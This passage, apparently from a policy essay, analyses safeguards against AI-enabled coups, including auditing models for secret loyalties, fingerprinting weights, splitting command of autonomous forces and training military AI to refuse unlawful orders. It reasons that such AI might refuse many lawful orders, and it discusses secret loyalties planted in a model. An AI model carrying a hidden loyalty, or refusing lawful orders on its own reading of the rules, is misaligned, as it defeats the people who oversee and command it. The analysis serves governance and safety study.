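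Counterbalancing can also provoke coups. According to a summary by Hamilton College, where De Bruin taught, an earlier paper of hers found that it frequently does so, although the attempts are more likely to fail. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) attributes new attempts to resentment in the regular military. The officers who overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 resented the favours he had shown his guard regiment, which resisted them but lost.

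Whether a counterweight makes a ruler safer depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the number of attempts. About half of coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. If a rival force reduced that to a third, the ruler would be safer as long as attempts became less than 50 per cent more frequent. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the harm to everyone else, since a failed coup can kill many people. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from earlier findings that the effect of such measures depends heavily on timing, because the army may retaliate while the ruler is setting them up.

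Civil war is the worst of these risks. New Books Network's *Erica de De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups D'État"* lists an effect on the likelihood of civil war among them. De Bruin's book uses data on security forces in 100 countries. In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces partly as a counterweight to the army. The two forces removed him together in April 2019 and went to war with each other in April 2023.

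The evidence does not transfer easily to machines. People in a rival force resist because they have something to lose, while robots would resist only if designed to. Most counterweights also protect the ruler, so they are of little use against an executive coup and may help carry one out. Forces that answer to different elected officials might be a better model, as the American National Guard answers to state governors until the president takes command of it.

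### Who could remove each safeguard

Davidson and colleagues recommend a long list of safeguards and admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them. They think others would be hard for one person to remove, such as a supplier's terms of service, because a government cannot change a contract by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how limited this protection is. The company kept its terms, but the Pentagon punished it and found suppliers with fewer objections.

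Their better argument is that many people would seize power only if it were easy. A safeguard can deter these people even if a determined president could eventually remove it.

| Safeguard | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Several AI suppliers | The defence ministry, by buying from only one |
| Split command of autonomous forces | The president or defence minister, unless a statute requires it |
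| Legislative oversight | A majority in the legislature |
| Outside auditors | The developer, unless a law requires them |
| Wider access to internal models | The developer, or a government that classifies the models |
| Several AI projects | A government that merges them, or a developer that buys its rivals |

**Using several AI suppliers** eases both sides of the dilemma. A government that can switch suppliers has less need to capture a developer that turns against it, and a president who captures one developer gains only part of the AI on which the army relies. This works only while the developers' systems are similarly capable. The defence ministry could also end the arrangement without announcing it, by letting all but one of the contracts expire.

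Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to split command of autonomous forces. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general would have to give orders through many people who might refuse. Alternatively, a large force could act together only after several senior officers had approved its orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. The first arrangement seems safer against a coup, because a president could quickly replace a few senior officers.

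Another proposal is a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. This would help if a supplier had built a secret loyalty into the AI. But plotters who gained control of the switch could use it to stop loyal forces from intervening, so no single office should hold it for the whole army.

**Legislative oversight.** Congress's experience with nuclear weapons is discouraging. From 1954 the law required the Pentagon to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". Yet this unusually powerful committee learned of the 1960 decision to put complete nuclear weapons on allied aircraft only after the new procedures had taken effect. Its inspection led to locks on the weapons, which corrected a mistake the committee had learned about too late to prevent.

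Legislators overseeing AI would have even less time, since a model can change within weeks. Davidson and colleagues want developers and officials to inform members of all the major parties, which would make it harder for the president's own party to suppress a warning. A majority could still end the arrangement, just as Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977.

**Outside auditors.** Auditors could look for secret loyalties in AI models and check whether a developer followed its own rules. They would need the training data, the code and records of how staff used the company's AI. Davidson and colleagues also propose taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short number computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Several institutions could store the fingerprint and compare it with that of the model an army was running. This would reveal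 later tampering, but not a loyalty trained into the model before the fingerprint was taken.

The White House accord's promise of outside auditors is voluntary, and a law would be harder for the companies to escape. If the legislature appointed the auditors and only a court could dismiss them, they would be freer than the president's own appointees to check whether a model was loyal to him.

**Wider access to internal models** would make it harder for a chief executive or a president to keep the best AI advice for himself. Davidson and colleagues would generally give the public AI that is good at strategy, but would give AI that is good at hacking first to people defending important systems. Military research would stay secret, but several government bodies would supervise it. Adding users creates more opportunities to steal the models, and access alone may not make users equal, since a president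 with a million copies of a model could still do far more than a legislator with ten.

**One national project or several.** A single project would not have to race domestic rivals and could spend more on safety and security. But a president would have only one organisation to capture, and outsiders would struggle to audit it. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless other dangers made it necessary.

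They are probably right about the capture dilemma. If a government centralised AI development, it could require legislative approval for senior appointments and dismissals, and it could license several companies to sell access to the models. Even with these safeguards, a president would probably find it easier to dominate such a project than several competing companies.

### Should military AI refuse unlawful orders?

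Custody rules and divided keys no longer protect against a coup once a president has a working model. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders would still be an obstacle, because he would have to retrain it first. It would also refuse to help the developer's chief executive act against the government. Training an AI to refuse is therefore one of the few safeguards that could reduce the danger from both the president and the developer.

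In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argued for "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. They warned against "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes on request. Davidson and colleagues likewise want military AI to obey the law even when ordered to break it. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with an insurrection. They also want AI to alert independent bodies when someone asks it for help with a coup.

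One objection, similar to Palmer Luckey's complaint about Anthropic's limits, is that refusal gives the AI's designer a veto over an elected government. This objection would be much weaker if parliament wrote and published the rules. But someone would still have to train the AI to apply them, and no list of rules covers every case.

Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for AI to interpret an unclear rule, and see a danger in each. If it follows what the rule's author intended, it may act on intentions that nobody else can see. If it defers completely to a court or committee, that body could use the AI to seize power. If it decides for itself which reading is reasonable, it may act on a loophole that no one anticipated.

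An AI designed to refuse unlawful orders could also refuse lawful ones in combat. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. It refuses nine of the ten, but also 1 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 100. Only about 8 per cent of its refusals are justified. In a war, a hundred mistaken refusals could lead to many deaths, and an enemy who understood the AI's rules for refusing orders might stage scenes that made lawful attacks look criminal.

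This argument is strong against asking AI to assess the legality of every battlefield order, but weaker against a narrow rule that protects parliaments, courts and elections at home. Armies seldom have a lawful reason to act against those institutions, so refusals would be rarer and a larger share of them would be justified. A narrow rule would also interfere less with an elected government's policies.

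### One ambiguous order under two designs

Suppose a parliament is due to vote at 3 p.m. on removing the president. At 1 p.m. he orders an automated guard unit to clear the building and let nobody in until further notice, because the intelligence service has reported a bomb. The speaker thinks the report is invented and tells members to stay. The law allows the president to protect public buildings in an emergency but forbids anyone to obstruct parliament.

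A unit that simply obeys its commander checks that the order is genuine and empties the building by 1:30. It may have saved hundreds of lives if there is a bomb, but if there is none, the president has stopped the vote. Only someone who handled the order before it reached the unit could have prevented the false evacuation, and an automated headquarters might have no such person.

A president might cite a bomb threat to order a military AI unit to clear parliament during a vote. A unit designed to refuse unlawful orders has to decide which law takes priority, and its answer depends on how it interprets unclear rules. If it follows the intentions of the defence ministry lawyers who wrote the rules, and they privately meant the president to prevail, it clears the building. If it predicts how the constitutional court would rule, it probably protects the vote, unless the president has packed the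 court. If it relies on its own reading of the wording, it might conclude that evacuating a parliament does not obstruct it. And if it refuses the order when the bomb is real, the people it meant to protect could die.

The designers could do better by having the unit treat the two parts of the order separately. Clearing the building protects lives and can be reversed within hours, whereas keeping members out until further notice could end the president's accountability to parliament. The unit could help everyone leave, escort the members to another hall and refuse to stop them from meeting there. It would do this only if its designers had anticipated such a case. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing military AI on an enormous number of unlikely and controversial situations before any army deploys it.

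The president could respond by having the unit retrained, but that would probably take longer than the two hours before the vote. He could also send police officers to lock the second hall, but then he would again depend on people who could refuse.
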